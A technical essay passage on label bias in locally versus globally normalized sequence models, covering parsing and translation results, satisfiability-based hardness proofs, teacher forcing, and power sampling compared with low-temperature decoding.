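Smith and Johnson (2007) first proved the theorem, for a narrower class of models, in *Weighted and Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars Are Equally Expressive*. They thanked Michael Collins, who later co-authored the Andor paper, for pointing out examples of this kind.

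Andor and colleagues also explain that the model can handle both inputs if it has access to the next symbol when it tags b. No fixed amount of lookahead is enough in general, because an input with more copies of b can put the decisive symbol out of range. However, a local model with access to the whole input at every step can represent any distribution over tag sequences.

The theorem therefore needs two conditions, local normalization and a partial view of the input. Smith and Johnson also show that local normalization alone does not weaken a model. Their main result is that hidden Markov models, which normalize locally, can express exactly the same conditional distributions as conditional random fields with the same chain structure. The maximum-entropy Markov model is weaker because it normalizes locally while treating the input as given and reading it piece by piece.

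### Parsing and sentence compression

Parsing experiments by Andor and colleagues show how much a partial view of the sentence can matter. They measured the share of words that a parser attached to the correct head, meaning the word that each one depends on. When the parser could not look ahead in the sentence, a greedy local model scored 76.96%, a local model with beam search 81.35%, and a global model with beam search 93.60%. With lookahead, the local model with beam search scored 93.07% and the global model 94.01%, which reduced the gap between them from about 12 percentage points to about one.

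Andor and colleagues suggest that label bias may explain much of the remaining point. That is possible, especially since their "full lookahead" parser takes its features only from the words and structure around its current position, not from the whole sentence. But the two models also differed in their training. The local one learned to predict each decision from a correct prefix. The global one started with the same training, then learned to rank the correct analysis above alternatives found by its own beam search. Some of its advantage may come from this additional training.

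In part-of-speech tagging, where the models' input included three words on either side of the word being tagged, the differences were small. Average accuracy over the test sets was 97.29% for the greedy local model, 97.30% for the local model with beam search and 97.47% for the global model.

The clearest failure came in sentence compression, where the model reads a news sentence and marks each word as "keep" or "drop". One sentence reported that Pakistan's former leader Pervez Musharraf had appeared in court on treason charges. With beam search, the local model dropped every word. It gave this empty result a probability of 0.16 and the sensible compression found by greedy decoding 0.13, so the error came from the model rather than the search. The global model gave the empty result a probability below 0.0001.

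A likely reason is that after a run of dropped words, dropping the next one is nearly certain and barely lowers the output's total probability, while keeping a word introduces several plausible alternatives. With a probability of 0.16, the empty output would appear about once in six attempts under plain sampling. This falsely favoured output has a substantial total probability, unlike the all-heads sequence in the coin-tossing illustration.

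### Models that see the whole input

Local and global models are equally expressive in principle once every step has access to the whole input. In *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization*, Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2019) argue that a second kind of label bias can remain because real systems cannot search through all possible outputs. Suppose a beam holds one good prefix and one bad one. In a local model, the probabilities of the bad prefix's continuations must sum to one, just like those of the good prefix, so the bad continuations compete for places on the beam. A global model can learn to give every continuation of the bad prefix a low score, so they drop off the beam.

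They tested this by training both the local and the global models on the results of their own beam search, so that both encountered search errors during training. One task was supertagging, in which the model gives each word one of 1,284 detailed grammatical categories. In one version of this task, the model saw only the words up to the current one, and in the other it saw the whole sentence. The second task was translation from German to English, scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

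Each run started from a model with ordinary local training. Raw scores from such a model work badly in a global model, so Goyal and colleagues also prepared "self-normalized" starting models, whose softmax denominators stay close to one.

| Starting model | Normalization in beam training | Tagging, earlier words only | Tagging, whole sentence | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Local | 83.9% | 93.76% | 29.28 |
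| Ordinary | Global | 83.93% | 93.73% | 26.24 |
| Self-normalized | Local | 83.35% | 92.78% | 27.71 |
| Self-normalized | Global | 85.50% | 92.63% | 29.27 |

Normalization made no real difference when taggers had the whole sentence as input. When they had only part of it, the best global model beat the best local one by 1.6 points, as one would expect from the theorem. Giving taggers the rest of the sentence produced a larger gain, about eight points. So did beam training, which raised the ordinary local tagger from 77.76% to 83.9% with no change in normalization.

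Goyal and colleagues conclude from the translation results that global models work better when search is inexact. Global models score about 1.6 BLEU points higher in the self-normalized rows, but the best local and global systems differ by only 0.01 points, and which type scores higher depends on the starting model. The argument about crowded beams is sensible, but these results are weak evidence that it matters much.

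There is similar evidence from semantic parsing, the task of turning a request in ordinary language into code. In *A Globally Normalized Neural Model for Semantic Parsing*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) expected label bias because their parser builds a program from grammar rules, and some rules allow far more next steps than others. A rule that requires a variable name allows many, each with a low probability, so a local model tends to avoid such rules early on.

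Their global model improved exact matches on ATIS, a set of flight queries, from 75.63% to 76.32%, and the BLEU score on CoNaLa, a set of short Python tasks, from 25.84 to 27.08. On Spider, a larger set of database queries, the global and local models scored about the same (73.69% and 73.79%). Huang and colleagues conjecture that the pretrained language model they used for Spider had learned the step-by-step probabilities well enough to remove most of the bias. But Spider also had about twice as many training examples as ATIS, so the additional data could also explain the result. If the conjecture is right, label bias should matter even less in today's language models, which have had far more pretraining.

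### Empty translations

Translation systems receive the whole source sentence, yet they can assign a higher probability to an empty output than to any real translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured how often this happens by finding the single most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that this kind of search is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. It was feasible for translation because each added word lowers a text's probability, so the program could abandon a prefix as soon as it became less probable than the best complete translation found so far.

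The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and almost always empty for source sentences longer than 40 tokens. Exact search got a BLEU score of 2.1, compared with 29.3 for greedy decoding and 30.3 for beam search with ten beams. Neither greedy decoding nor beam search returned any empty translations. Beam search missed the most probable output for 57.7% of sentences, and these misses kept its translations usable.

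Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out the empty output by requiring translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, but many of the most probable translations were still much too short. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) gives an example in which a model ranks the empty output first and the best translation tenth.

It is unsettled whether local normalization causes this preference for short translations. Stahlberg and Byrne cite Sountsov and Sarawagi, who blamed locally normalized training for underrating the correct translation relative to shorter ones, but they also cite researchers who blame poor calibration or noisy training data. They did not test a global model. The most probable output of their larger, more carefully tuned system was empty for 25.8% of sentences, half the rate of their main system, although the larger system also normalized locally. Goyal and colleagues' global model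 produced translations closer to the right length than the matching local model did (96% of the reference length, against 92%), but both models' translations were still too short.

In these results, picking one word at a time gave good translations, while the model's most probable complete output was empty for about half of the sentences. Whole-sequence search therefore may not repair an early commitment to a bad first word.

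### What carries over to chatbots

A parser without lookahead reads the evidence against an early choice only after it has made that choice. A chatbot answering a single question has the whole input before it starts. GPT-4 had all four digits of 9677 before it wrote "No", and it received no further input while it wrote the rest of its answer. Andor and colleagues recommend letting every step see the whole input as a remedy, but every step of GPT-4's answer already could.

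The two cases are still loosely similar. A network that cannot work out in one pass whether a number is prime must still choose between "Yes" and "No", much as the tagger must choose between B and D before the next symbol arrives. However, a network with more computation could answer the question about 9677 from the prompt, while no network could tag b correctly from "a b" alone.

Classical label bias applies more directly when new input arrives partway through. Ou (2022), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, gives the example of live speech recognition, where the system must write each word shortly after hearing it. Ou also cites work in which global normalization significantly improved accuracy. For a chatbot, the new input could be another message from the user or the result of a tool such as a web search or a program that reads files.

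Suppose a system keeps two drafts of an answer, one with probability 0.6 that asserts a file exists and one with probability 0.4 that asserts it is missing. The system then calls the same tool in both drafts, and the result shows that the file is missing. If the system ranks drafts only by the probability of the model's own words, this result does not change the ranking, and the wrong draft stays ahead.

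The system could also multiply each draft's probability by the probability the model assigned to the tool's report after that draft. Suppose the wrong draft had a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4, and the report had a probability of 0.01 after the wrong draft and 0.9 after the right one. The products would be 0.006 and 0.36, so the right draft would have about 98% of the total. A hidden Markov model distinguishes "rib" from "rob" in the same way. This method doesn't need global normalization, because a language model can assign probabilities to the tool's words as well as to its own.

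Most chatbots, however, keep only one draft, and the user may already have read it when the tool result arrives. Neither kind of normalization can then remove the false statement. The model can only correct it in later text, and whether it does depends on how it continues from a prefix that contains the error.

Having few allowed continuations can also distort a modern model's output when a program forces it into a fixed format, such as valid code. At each step, the program removes the tokens that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) illustrates the effect with a model that writes three binary digits at random, under the rule that exactly one of them must be 1. The valid outputs are 001, 010 and 100, and each should have a probability of one third. But the model writes 1 first half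 the time, and after that only 100 is possible, so 100 has a probability of one half and the other two have one quarter each.

The decoding is at fault, since the model itself gives all three outputs the same probability. To correct this, the program would need to know at each step the probability that the model would go on to complete a valid text. Pachet and Roy prove that computing such corrections exactly is intractable in general, even for some very simple formats. A required format could therefore make a false answer more likely if it left that answer with fewer valid continuations than the true one, but the binary example doesn't show how often this happens.

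### "Tom likes tea"

Ou claims more broadly that label bias also affects models that generate text without any input. If that were true, the difference between parsers and chatbots would matter much less. Ou's example has three training sentences, "Tom likes tea", "John likes tea" and the mistaken "Alice like tea". A good model should learn that "likes" is the usual form and prefer "Alice likes tea" to "Tom like tea", although neither sentence appears in the training data.

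Ou trains a local bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous word alone. Neither "Alice likes" nor "Tom like" appears in its training data, so it gives both pairs the same small probability $\varepsilon$. In that data, "tea" always follows "likes" and "like", so its probability is 1 after either word. Both test sentences therefore get the same probability, $0.33\varepsilon$. An energy-based model with similar word-pair features gives the correct sentence a log-probability of −7.06 and the incorrect one −7.79, which makes the correct sentence about twice as probable. Ou attributes the difference to local normalization, but notes that the harm depends on the data and the model and that the question needs more theoretical work.

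A simpler explanation for the tie is the local model's smoothing rule, which assigns probabilities to pairs that never occurred. The rule ignores how common each word is, so both unseen pairs get the same probability. A standard alternative mixes in overall word frequencies. Since "likes" occurs twice in the training data and "like" once, a local model with this alternative rule would also prefer "Alice likes tea" by two to one.

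Global normalization does not directly explain the energy-based model's preference either. In the training data, "like" always follows "Alice" and "likes" always follows "Tom", and the model has a feature for each of these pairs. Maximum-likelihood training run to convergence would therefore push the probability of both test sentences to zero. Their finite scores must come from early stopping or some other form of smoothing.

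Existing theory also contradicts the claim, at least as a claim about what local models can represent. Andor and colleagues limit their theorem to models that label a given input, and they note that the results for models of complete data are quite different. For models of complete data, Smith and Johnson describe earlier proofs that locally and globally normalized models with the same chain structure can express exactly the same distributions. A local bigram model can thus match Ou's energy-based model by giving "likes" a probability of about 0.26% after "Alice" and "like" a probability of about 0.12% after "Tom".

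## What can be proved about normalizing one word at a time

A local bigram model can copy Ou's energy-based model exactly. Blondel and colleagues prove more generally that every energy-based model over texts of limited length has a locally normalized counterpart that gives each text the same probability. The theorem assumes that the model has the whole prompt at every step, which the taggers in Andor and colleagues' proof lacked. It also gives a formula for the counterpart's scores, which shows what information a local model needs before it picks a word.

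### Putting the future into the score

Suppose the global model's total score for a text is the sum of immediate scores $r(\text{prefix}, v)$, one for each token $v$ added to a prefix. This loses no generality, because a score defined only on finished texts can be assigned entirely to the end marker. For any prefix, let $Z(\text{prefix})$ be the sum, over every way of finishing the text, of the exponential of the total remaining score, and let $V(\text{prefix}) = \log Z(\text{prefix})$.

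By the chain rule, the probability of the next token $v$ is the total probability of all texts that begin with the prefix and $v$, divided by the total probability of all texts that begin with the prefix. The scores inside the prefix and the global denominator appear in both totals and cancel, which leaves

$$p(v \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{e^{r(\text{prefix},\, v)}\, Z(\text{prefix}+v)}{\sum_{u} e^{r(\text{prefix},\, u)}\, Z(\text{prefix}+u)}$$

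This is an ordinary softmax over next tokens, with the score

$$q(\text{prefix}, v) = r(\text{prefix}, v) + V(\text{prefix}+v)$$

Nothing can follow the end marker, so the second term drops out at that step. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives back the global model. The denominator at each step is $Z$ of the current prefix, which is also a factor in the numerator of the step before, so everything cancels except the immediate scores and the first denominator, which is the global sum.

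The toy version of the 9677 question provides a quick check. The "Yes" text gets a score of $\log 4$ and each of the six "No" texts gets a score of 0, with each score assigned to the part after the first word.

| First word | Immediate score $r$ | Sum over what can follow | $V$ | $q = r + V$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0 | 4 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.4 |
| "No" | 0 | 6 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 0.6 |

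The counterpart gives both openings and all seven texts the same probabilities as before. A local model that used only the immediate scores would instead begin with "Yes" and "No" equally often.

If every false factorization scored ten points lower, a local model without $V$ would still begin with "No" half the time because of label bias. In the counterpart, this penalty would lower $V$ after "No" from 1.79 to −8.21, and the probability of "No" as a first word would fall from 60% to about 0.007%. A local model therefore has label bias only to the extent that its scores omit or misestimate $V$.

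The theorem shows that the two models assign the same probability to every text, so they also have the same most probable text and give every claim the same total probability. This holds whether or not the claim is true, so if the global model gives a false claim more probability than the true one, the local model does too.

### What the conversion costs

Converting a local model to a global one takes little computation. The immediate score is $q - V$, and each softmax already computes $V$ as the logarithm of its denominator, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the text. Converting a global model to a local one requires summing over all possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) points out that even the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love" requires such a sum.

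The sums are manageable when the future depends on only a small part of the past. In first-order Markov models, where each word depends only on the one before, Pachet and Roy note that a program can sample with exactly the right probabilities even under many formal constraints. Something similar holds for the grammars in Smith and Johnson's title, which build sentences by expanding symbols such as "noun phrase". A weighted grammar can give its rules any positive weights and normalizes over whole sentence structures, while in a probabilistic grammar the probabilities of the rules for each symbol sum to one. Converting a weighted grammar to a probabilistic one involves multiplying each rule's weight by the total weight of everything that can be built from it, which is the same correction as $V$. Because a grammar has a fixed list of symbols, it needs only one such total per symbol, whereas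 a language model needs one for every prefix.

Training does not require the explicit conversion. Blondel and colleagues prove that maximum-likelihood training has the same minimum loss for local and global models if each can represent any function of its inputs, and that the best local model is the counterpart of the best global one. The toy example suggests why. If 60% of the training answers to a question begin with "No", a model can learn that figure by counting first words. Every answer in the data comes with its continuation, so the count already includes all six factorizations. But counting only works for prompts that recur. For a number that never appeared in the data, the network has to compute from the digits what the count would have been.

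The equivalence also covers reinforcement learning from rewards for complete answers. Developers commonly combine such a reward with a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier version. In the standard formulation, the ideal model's probability for each text is the old probability times the exponential of the reward, normalized once over all texts. This makes it an energy-based model. Suppose a grader takes three points off any answer with a false factorization. The ideal model would then begin with "Yes" 93% of the time instead of 40%. Although the grader scores only complete answers, its penalty has to change the probabilities of the first word.

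### How close a real network comes

A trained network only approximates the ideal scores. Blondel and colleagues bound the resulting error using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If texts have at most $T$ tokens and every score is within $\varepsilon$ of its ideal value, the divergence between the local model and the global one is at most $2T\varepsilon$.

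For texts of 1,000 tokens and scores within 0.01 of the ideal, the bound is 20, which would allow the two models to disagree almost completely. But this bound is loose when the errors are small, and a second-order expansion of the softmax gives $T\varepsilon^2/2$ instead. That is 0.05 in this example, so the total probability of a claim can differ by at most 16 percentage points between the models. Both bounds depend on the largest error after any prefix, so they guarantee little if the network's scores are far off after even one prefix.

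Blondel and colleagues also trained tiny models with so few possible texts that a computer can sum over all of them. They used either a vocabulary of 8 tokens and texts 4 tokens long (4,096 possible texts) or a vocabulary of 4 tokens and texts 8 tokens long (65,536). The networks had 3,633 or 76,609 parameters. The globally normalized models could read a text in both directions, while the locally normalized ones could read only from left to right. Their losses stayed close throughout training and converged to the same value. When nearly all the probability lay on a single text, the two kinds of model had matching distributions but different scores, because very different scores can produce almost the same probabilities near certainty.

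These runs confirm the algebra but provide little evidence about language. Each training step used the exact loss over all possible texts, so no text was missing from any model's training.

Blondel and colleagues acknowledge a wide gap between the theorem and practice, and they leave open how much harder $q$ is to learn than $r$. A global network only has to score a complete text, while a local one has to learn both the immediate score and $V$, a sum over every possible future, from the prefix alone. The equivalence does not account for optimization error, which arises when training stops short of the best solution, or approximation error, which arises when the network cannot represent that solution.

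### A next word as hard as satisfiability

For some distributions, no network of reasonable size can compute $V$. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, prove this with satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. One of their formulas is

$$(A_1 \text{ or not } A_2 \text{ or } A_3) \text{ and } (A_1 \text{ or not } A_4)$$

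The assignment 1101, which makes $A_3$ false and the other variables true, satisfies the formula. Checking an assignment is quick, but finding one that works may mean searching through $2^n$ possibilities for $n$ variables. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula.

Lin and colleagues consider texts that consist of a formula followed by an assignment. A text of length $\ell$ scores $(1/3)^{\ell+1}$ if the assignment satisfies the formula and zero otherwise. These scores are not yet normalized, so no exponential is needed. A short program can compute the score of any finished text, which is all an energy-based model has to do. A local model has to give the probability that the first digit of the assignment is 1.

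To show how hard that is, the proof turns any formula $F$ into a new formula $F'$ with one extra variable at the front. $F'$ is true if all its variables are false, or if the extra variable is true and the rest satisfy $F$. So the assignment 00…0 always satisfies $F'$. Any other satisfying assignment begins with 1, and one exists exactly when $F$ is satisfiable.

All satisfying assignments of $F'$ are equally likely, so if $F$ has $k$ satisfying assignments, the probability that the first digit after $F'$ is 1 is $k/(k+1)$. The formula above has 11, which gives 11/12. The probability is zero if $F$ is unsatisfiable and at least one half otherwise. We could therefore determine whether $F$ is satisfiable by using a local model that got this probability right to within 0.2.

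Lin and colleagues allow the local model's parameters to come from unlimited data, unlimited computation or even an oracle, and they allow longer texts to use more parameters. They require only that the number of parameters and the work per token grow no faster than a polynomial in the length of the text. P/poly is the class of problems that a computer can solve within these limits. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and satisfiability is among its hardest. If NP is not contained in P/poly, as theorists widely believe, no local model of this kind can match the distribution.

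Lin and colleagues prove that, for some distributions, even approximating the next-token probabilities to within any constant factor is infeasible. They also show that a local model that gives every valid text some probability will rank some invalid text at least as high as a valid one. Blondel and colleagues cite a theorem that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can approximate the ideal scores as closely as one likes. This is consistent with these limits because the network may have to become enormous as texts get longer.

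In October 2026, OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a version of satisfiability with three variables per clause, takes exponential time. The new algorithm takes time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, apart from a polynomial factor, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). This is less than exponential but more than any polynomial, so the algorithm does not refute the assumption behind Lin and colleagues' result.

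The algorithm also bears on their construction because it counts satisfying assignments, as does the one in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and that count is the $k$ that a local model needs. For formulas of this type, computing $k$ therefore takes somewhat less computation than theorists believed in 2021.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a related limit for an ordinary language model combined with a filter. If P ≠ NP, then for some pair of a fast local model and a fast yes-or-no check, no fast local model can produce exactly the texts that pass. For example, a program can quickly check every factorization in a finished answer by multiplying it out, but this does not guarantee that a fast model can write only answers that pass.

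All these results concern the worst case. In *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*, Du, Mei and Eisner (2023) call the hard distributions artificial (Eisner also worked on the proofs). They argue that ordinary language may still require some lookahead because speakers choose words to achieve a goal. To predict such a speaker's next word, a model must either plan while it writes or have stored the results of planning in its parameters.

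Du and colleagues tested this on 50 random 3-SAT formulas, using distributions in which an assignment becomes less likely with each clause it violates. A lookahead transformer, which could read randomly sampled continuations before choosing a digit, predicted 88.9% of digits correctly. A plain transformer predicted 87.5% with three layers and 88.6% with five, so two extra layers helped almost as much as the continuations. On some other tasks, Du and colleagues suspect that the lookahead model benefited from the additional computation without using the continuations at all.

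### What one pass can compute

A transformer may be unable to compute a next token that an ordinary program could find quickly. It passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions in parallel but needs the output of the layer below, so the number of sequential steps used to compute a token does not depend on the length of the prompt.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length can solve, in one pass, only problems in TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with gates that compare a count with a threshold. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends this limit to precision far beyond what is practical, so more exact arithmetic would not remove it.

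The flight questions are small instances of a general problem, deciding whether a chain of one-way flights connects two cities. Theorists do not expect any family of TC⁰ circuits to solve this problem for flight networks of every size, so it is probably outside the class. But this limit applies only as the input grows. A transformer with enough layers could trace every route among 14 cities in one pass, and a large enough one could memorize all the primes below 20,000. The theorem therefore does not prove that GPT-4 had to guess its first word.

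Writing out intermediate steps helps because the model runs another pass for each new token, and each pass can use all the text so far. A model can list the cities within one flight of the starting point, then those within two, and so on, so that each pass only has to extend the list a little. The number of consecutive steps then grows with the length of the text, even though every token still comes from a local softmax.

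Lin and colleagues have a related result about hidden text, such as reasoning the reader never sees. If a local model writes hidden symbols before the visible text, the visible texts it can produce may form any set in NP, including sets that no polynomial-size energy-based model can recognize. Hidden symbols after the visible text add no power. By the same logic, an explanation written after "No" cannot improve the choice of "No".

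Hidden steps do not make satisfiability easy, though. A model can write an assignment first and then write a formula that the assignment satisfies. But when a user supplies the formula, the model has to search for a satisfying assignment, and reasoning of polynomial length allows only a polynomial amount of computation.

### The dispute over teacher forcing

Even when a network can represent the right scores, training may not find them. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan argued in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) that teacher forcing itself can prevent a model from learning to look ahead.

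The test case is a star-shaped graph, with several arms of equal length extending from a centre. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the end of one arm, and the model has to write the path from the centre to that end. Only the first step is hard, because the model has to trace the right arm back from its end. Under teacher forcing, the correct first step is already in the prefix when the model learns the second, so it can get every later step right by following the only connection that continues the path. The models learned this shortcut but never learned the first step, so they picked an arm at random. They succeeded when they were trained to write the path backwards, because every step is then a simple lookup.

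Noci and colleagues, including Bachmann, make the related objection that next-token training forces a model to commit to one token at each step without exploring several continuations.

Blondel and colleagues reply that the objective is sound, because the model that minimizes the teacher-forcing loss has scores that include $V$ and therefore looks ahead. They think the problem is that training has difficulty reaching this minimum. They cite Frydenlund, who attributes the failures to overfitting on misleading patterns when the training signal is weak, rather than to an inherent inability of the models.

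The star graph supports their reply to a limited extent, because a model that plans has a lower loss than one that guesses. With five arms, guessing gives an average loss of $\log 5$, or about 1.6, on the first step, while planning gives zero. But once a model has learned the shortcut, planning lowers its loss on only one token in the path. A proof about where the minimum lies does not show that training will reach it, so Bachmann and Nagarajan's practical complaint still stands even if the objective is not at fault.

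The same distinction applies to Jelassi and colleagues' complaint that teacher forcing leaves models unprepared for compounding errors. A model at the exact minimum would write each text as often as it occurs in the training distribution, so it would add no errors of its own. Real models fall short of the minimum, and the theorem does not cover how they behave after a mistake.

### Where each kind of model pays

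Lin and colleagues compare four kinds of model by what each one has to give up.

| Kind of model | Reasonable size | Fast at scoring a finished text | Fast at writing a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy-based model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Local model with hidden steps | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lookup table | No | Yes | Yes |

The local model has all three advantages but cannot represent some distributions. The other models can represent more, but each gives up a different one of the three advantages.

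On ordinary text, the gain from global scoring has been small. In Lin and colleagues' pilot experiments, energy-based models predicted held-out text worse than comparable local ones, possibly because of how they had to be trained. A hybrid that multiplied a local model's probability for each text by a learned correction slightly improved predictions in every setting they tried, with two types of network and three collections of text. These results are averages over all kinds of text, so the benefit could be larger in the few places where a word depends heavily on what can follow it.

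The energy-based model for satisfiability scores every finished text correctly, but generating one still requires finding a satisfying assignment, the same search that the local model could not do. The difficulty comes from having to account for the rest of the text. A locally normalized model must do this work to assign each opening a probability, while an energy-based model puts it off until it has to generate a text.

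For 9677, a global model could check the multiplication in each finished answer and give every false factorization a low score. But to reject "No" as an opening, it would still have to establish that all factorizations fail, or write out complete answers and compare their scores.

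## The same model sampled word by word and by whole sequence

Researchers can use an ordinary language model to approximate comparing complete answers. They keep its parameters fixed and change only the decoding, rescaling probabilities either at every token or once over all complete texts. Any difference in the output then comes from the decoding. In the comparisons of taggers and parsers, differences were harder to attribute to normalization, because the local and global models had also learned different parameters.

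Under plain sampling, choosing text word by word and choosing whole sequences produce the same distribution of text. They differ only when decoding alters the model's probabilities, for example by sharpening them, discarding unlikely tokens or enforcing a format.

### Sharpening words and sharpening texts

Low-temperature sampling at a temperature of $1/\alpha$ raises each next-token probability to the power $\alpha$ and rescales at every step. Power sampling raises the probability of each complete text to the power $\alpha$ and rescales once:

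$$q_\alpha(y \mid x) = \prod_t \frac{p(y_t \mid \text{prefix})^\alpha}{z_t}, \qquad \pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

Here $q_\alpha$ is the low-temperature distribution, $\pi_\alpha$ is the power distribution, and $z_t$ is the sum of $p(v \mid \text{prefix})^\alpha$ over all possible next tokens $v$.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved that low-temperature sampling and power sampling produce different distributions. Their proof compares the weight each method gives a candidate token. Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of all the texts that could follow from the token, then raises the sum to the power $\alpha$. Power sampling raises the probability of each text to the power $\alpha$ before adding them up, which penalizes a token whose probability is spread over many texts.

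In the toy version of the 9677 question, "Yes" has one completion with probability 0.4, and "No" has six false factorizations with probability 0.1 each. With a power of 2, low-temperature sampling gives "Yes" a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and "No" a weight of $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Power sampling also gives "Yes" a weight of 0.16, but gives "No" only $6 \times 0.1^2 = 0.06$.

| Power | Temperature | "Yes" under low-temperature sampling | "Yes" under power sampling |
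|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 31% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 16% | 98% |

Karan and Du also give a general condition. Suppose one token has a single continuation and a total probability of $\varepsilon$, while another has a higher total probability $\varepsilon'$ spread evenly over $N$ continuations. Power sampling favours the first token if $\varepsilon > \varepsilon' / N^{1 - 1/\alpha}$, whereas low-temperature sampling always favours the second. In the 9677 example, power sampling would favour "Yes" if the model gave it a probability of at least 29% with a power of 2, or 21% with a power of 4.

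The denominators $z_t$ account for the whole difference. In *Power-SMC* (2026), Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues use the fact that a text's weight under power sampling is its low-temperature probability multiplied by all the denominators along the way:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) \propto q_\alpha(y \mid x) \prod_t z_t$$

When the model puts all its probability on one next token, $z_t$ equals 1. When it spreads its probability over many tokens, $z_t$ is close to zero. Power sampling therefore amounts to low-temperature sampling with a penalty at every step where the probability is spread out. With a power of 4, the six-way choice after "No" multiplies the sequence's weight by 1/216, while "Yes" has no penalty.

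Power sampling penalizes an answer spread over many wordings, whether the model is unsure of the facts or only of the wording. The number 9477 is not prime and can be split into two smaller factors in six ways, such as 3 × 3159 and 13 × 729. Suppose a model asked whether 9477 is prime gives "Yes, it is prime" a probability of 0.4 and "No" with each of the six correct factorizations a probability of 0.1. These are the same probabilities as before, but now the single wording is false and the six explanations are true. Power sampling with a power of 4 gives the false answer 98% of the time, while low-temperature sampling gives the true answer 84% of the time. Sharpening over whole texts helps only when the true answer is the one with its probability concentrated in few wordings.

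Karan and Du give a reason to expect this on reasoning tasks. They connect the penalized tokens to what other researchers call pivotal tokens, single choices that largely determine whether an answer succeeds. A bad pivotal token may be probable on average but leave the model with only improbable continuations. They also found that answers to mathematics problems tended to be correct more often when they had higher probability under the original model.

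A toy example in *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption. A model asked for 2 + 2 either plans (probability 0.4) and is then right 95% of the time, or guesses (probability 0.6) and is right 55% of the time. These numbers imply that plain sampling gives the right answer 71% of the time. With a power of 4, low-temperature sampling gives it 74% of the time and power sampling 86%. Power sampling does best because planning is both more reliable and less spread out across answers.

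### Revising a draft at random

Nobody can sum over all texts to compute the power distribution. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that needs only the ratio of two texts' probabilities, so the global sum cancels. Their procedure works as follows:

1. The model drafts the first 192 tokens at a low temperature, usually 0.25.
2. The program picks a random position in the draft, keeps everything before it and has the model rewrite the rest.
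3. The program computes an acceptance probability from the old and new versions:

$$A = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{p(\text{new})}{p(\text{old})}\right)^{\alpha} \cdot \frac{q(\text{old})}{q(\text{new})}\right)$$

4. It keeps the new version with probability $A$ and otherwise returns to the old one.
5. After ten attempts, the model drafts another 192 tokens, and the process repeats on the longer text.

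The factor $q(\text{old})/q(\text{new})$ corrects for the fact that the low-temperature model proposes some rewrites more often than others.

Suppose the current draft answers "No" with one of the false factorizations of 9677, and the program rewrites from the first word. With a power of 4, the model proposes "Yes" 16% of the time. The formula then gives 216, which is capped at 1, so the program always accepts. It accepts a move from "Yes" back to a false factorization with probability 1/216, or about 0.5%. After enough attempts, the draft will read "Yes" 98% of the time.

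Unlike ordinary decoding, this procedure can replace an early word, but only if the random position falls on or before that word. If the position falls after "No", the model can only replace one false factorization with another. Karan and Du's answers to mathematics problems averaged 679 tokens. With their settings, the program would restart an answer of that length from its first word in only about one run in ten.

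Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a follow-up also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, made this objection and changed where the cuts fall. Their program is more likely to cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just risen, because a real decision often occurs there, such as whether to prove something by induction or by contradiction. They adjust the acceptance formula so that the target stays the same. In a simplified model of reasoning, they prove that the time to reach the power distribution with their cuts grows with the number of decisions in a text, while with uniformly random cuts it can grow with the number of tokens. They report better accuracy than with uniform cuts on mathematics, programming and science questions.

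Two other methods avoid rewriting. In the first, Ji and colleagues correct each next-token probability before the model chooses the token. They prove that power sampling is low-temperature sampling with one extra factor per token, the sum of $p(\text{continuation})^\alpha$ over everything that could follow. The factor is 1 for "Yes" and 1/216 for "No". It plays the same role as the look-ahead term in the proof that local and global models are equivalent. Their program estimates the factor by sampling eight continuations of each of the eight most probable candidates. The program works on blocks of text and does not look ahead to the end of the answer.

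Azizi and colleagues generate 64 drafts in parallel at a low temperature and weight each by the running product of its $z_t$. Every 64 tokens, they check whether a few drafts hold most of the weight. If so, they copy the heavy drafts, drop the light ones and reset the weights. A draft that began with "No" can thus be replaced by one that began with "Yes", if any of the 64 did. This resembles beam search, except that the drafts are both sampled and selected at random.

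### Scores on mathematics, code and science

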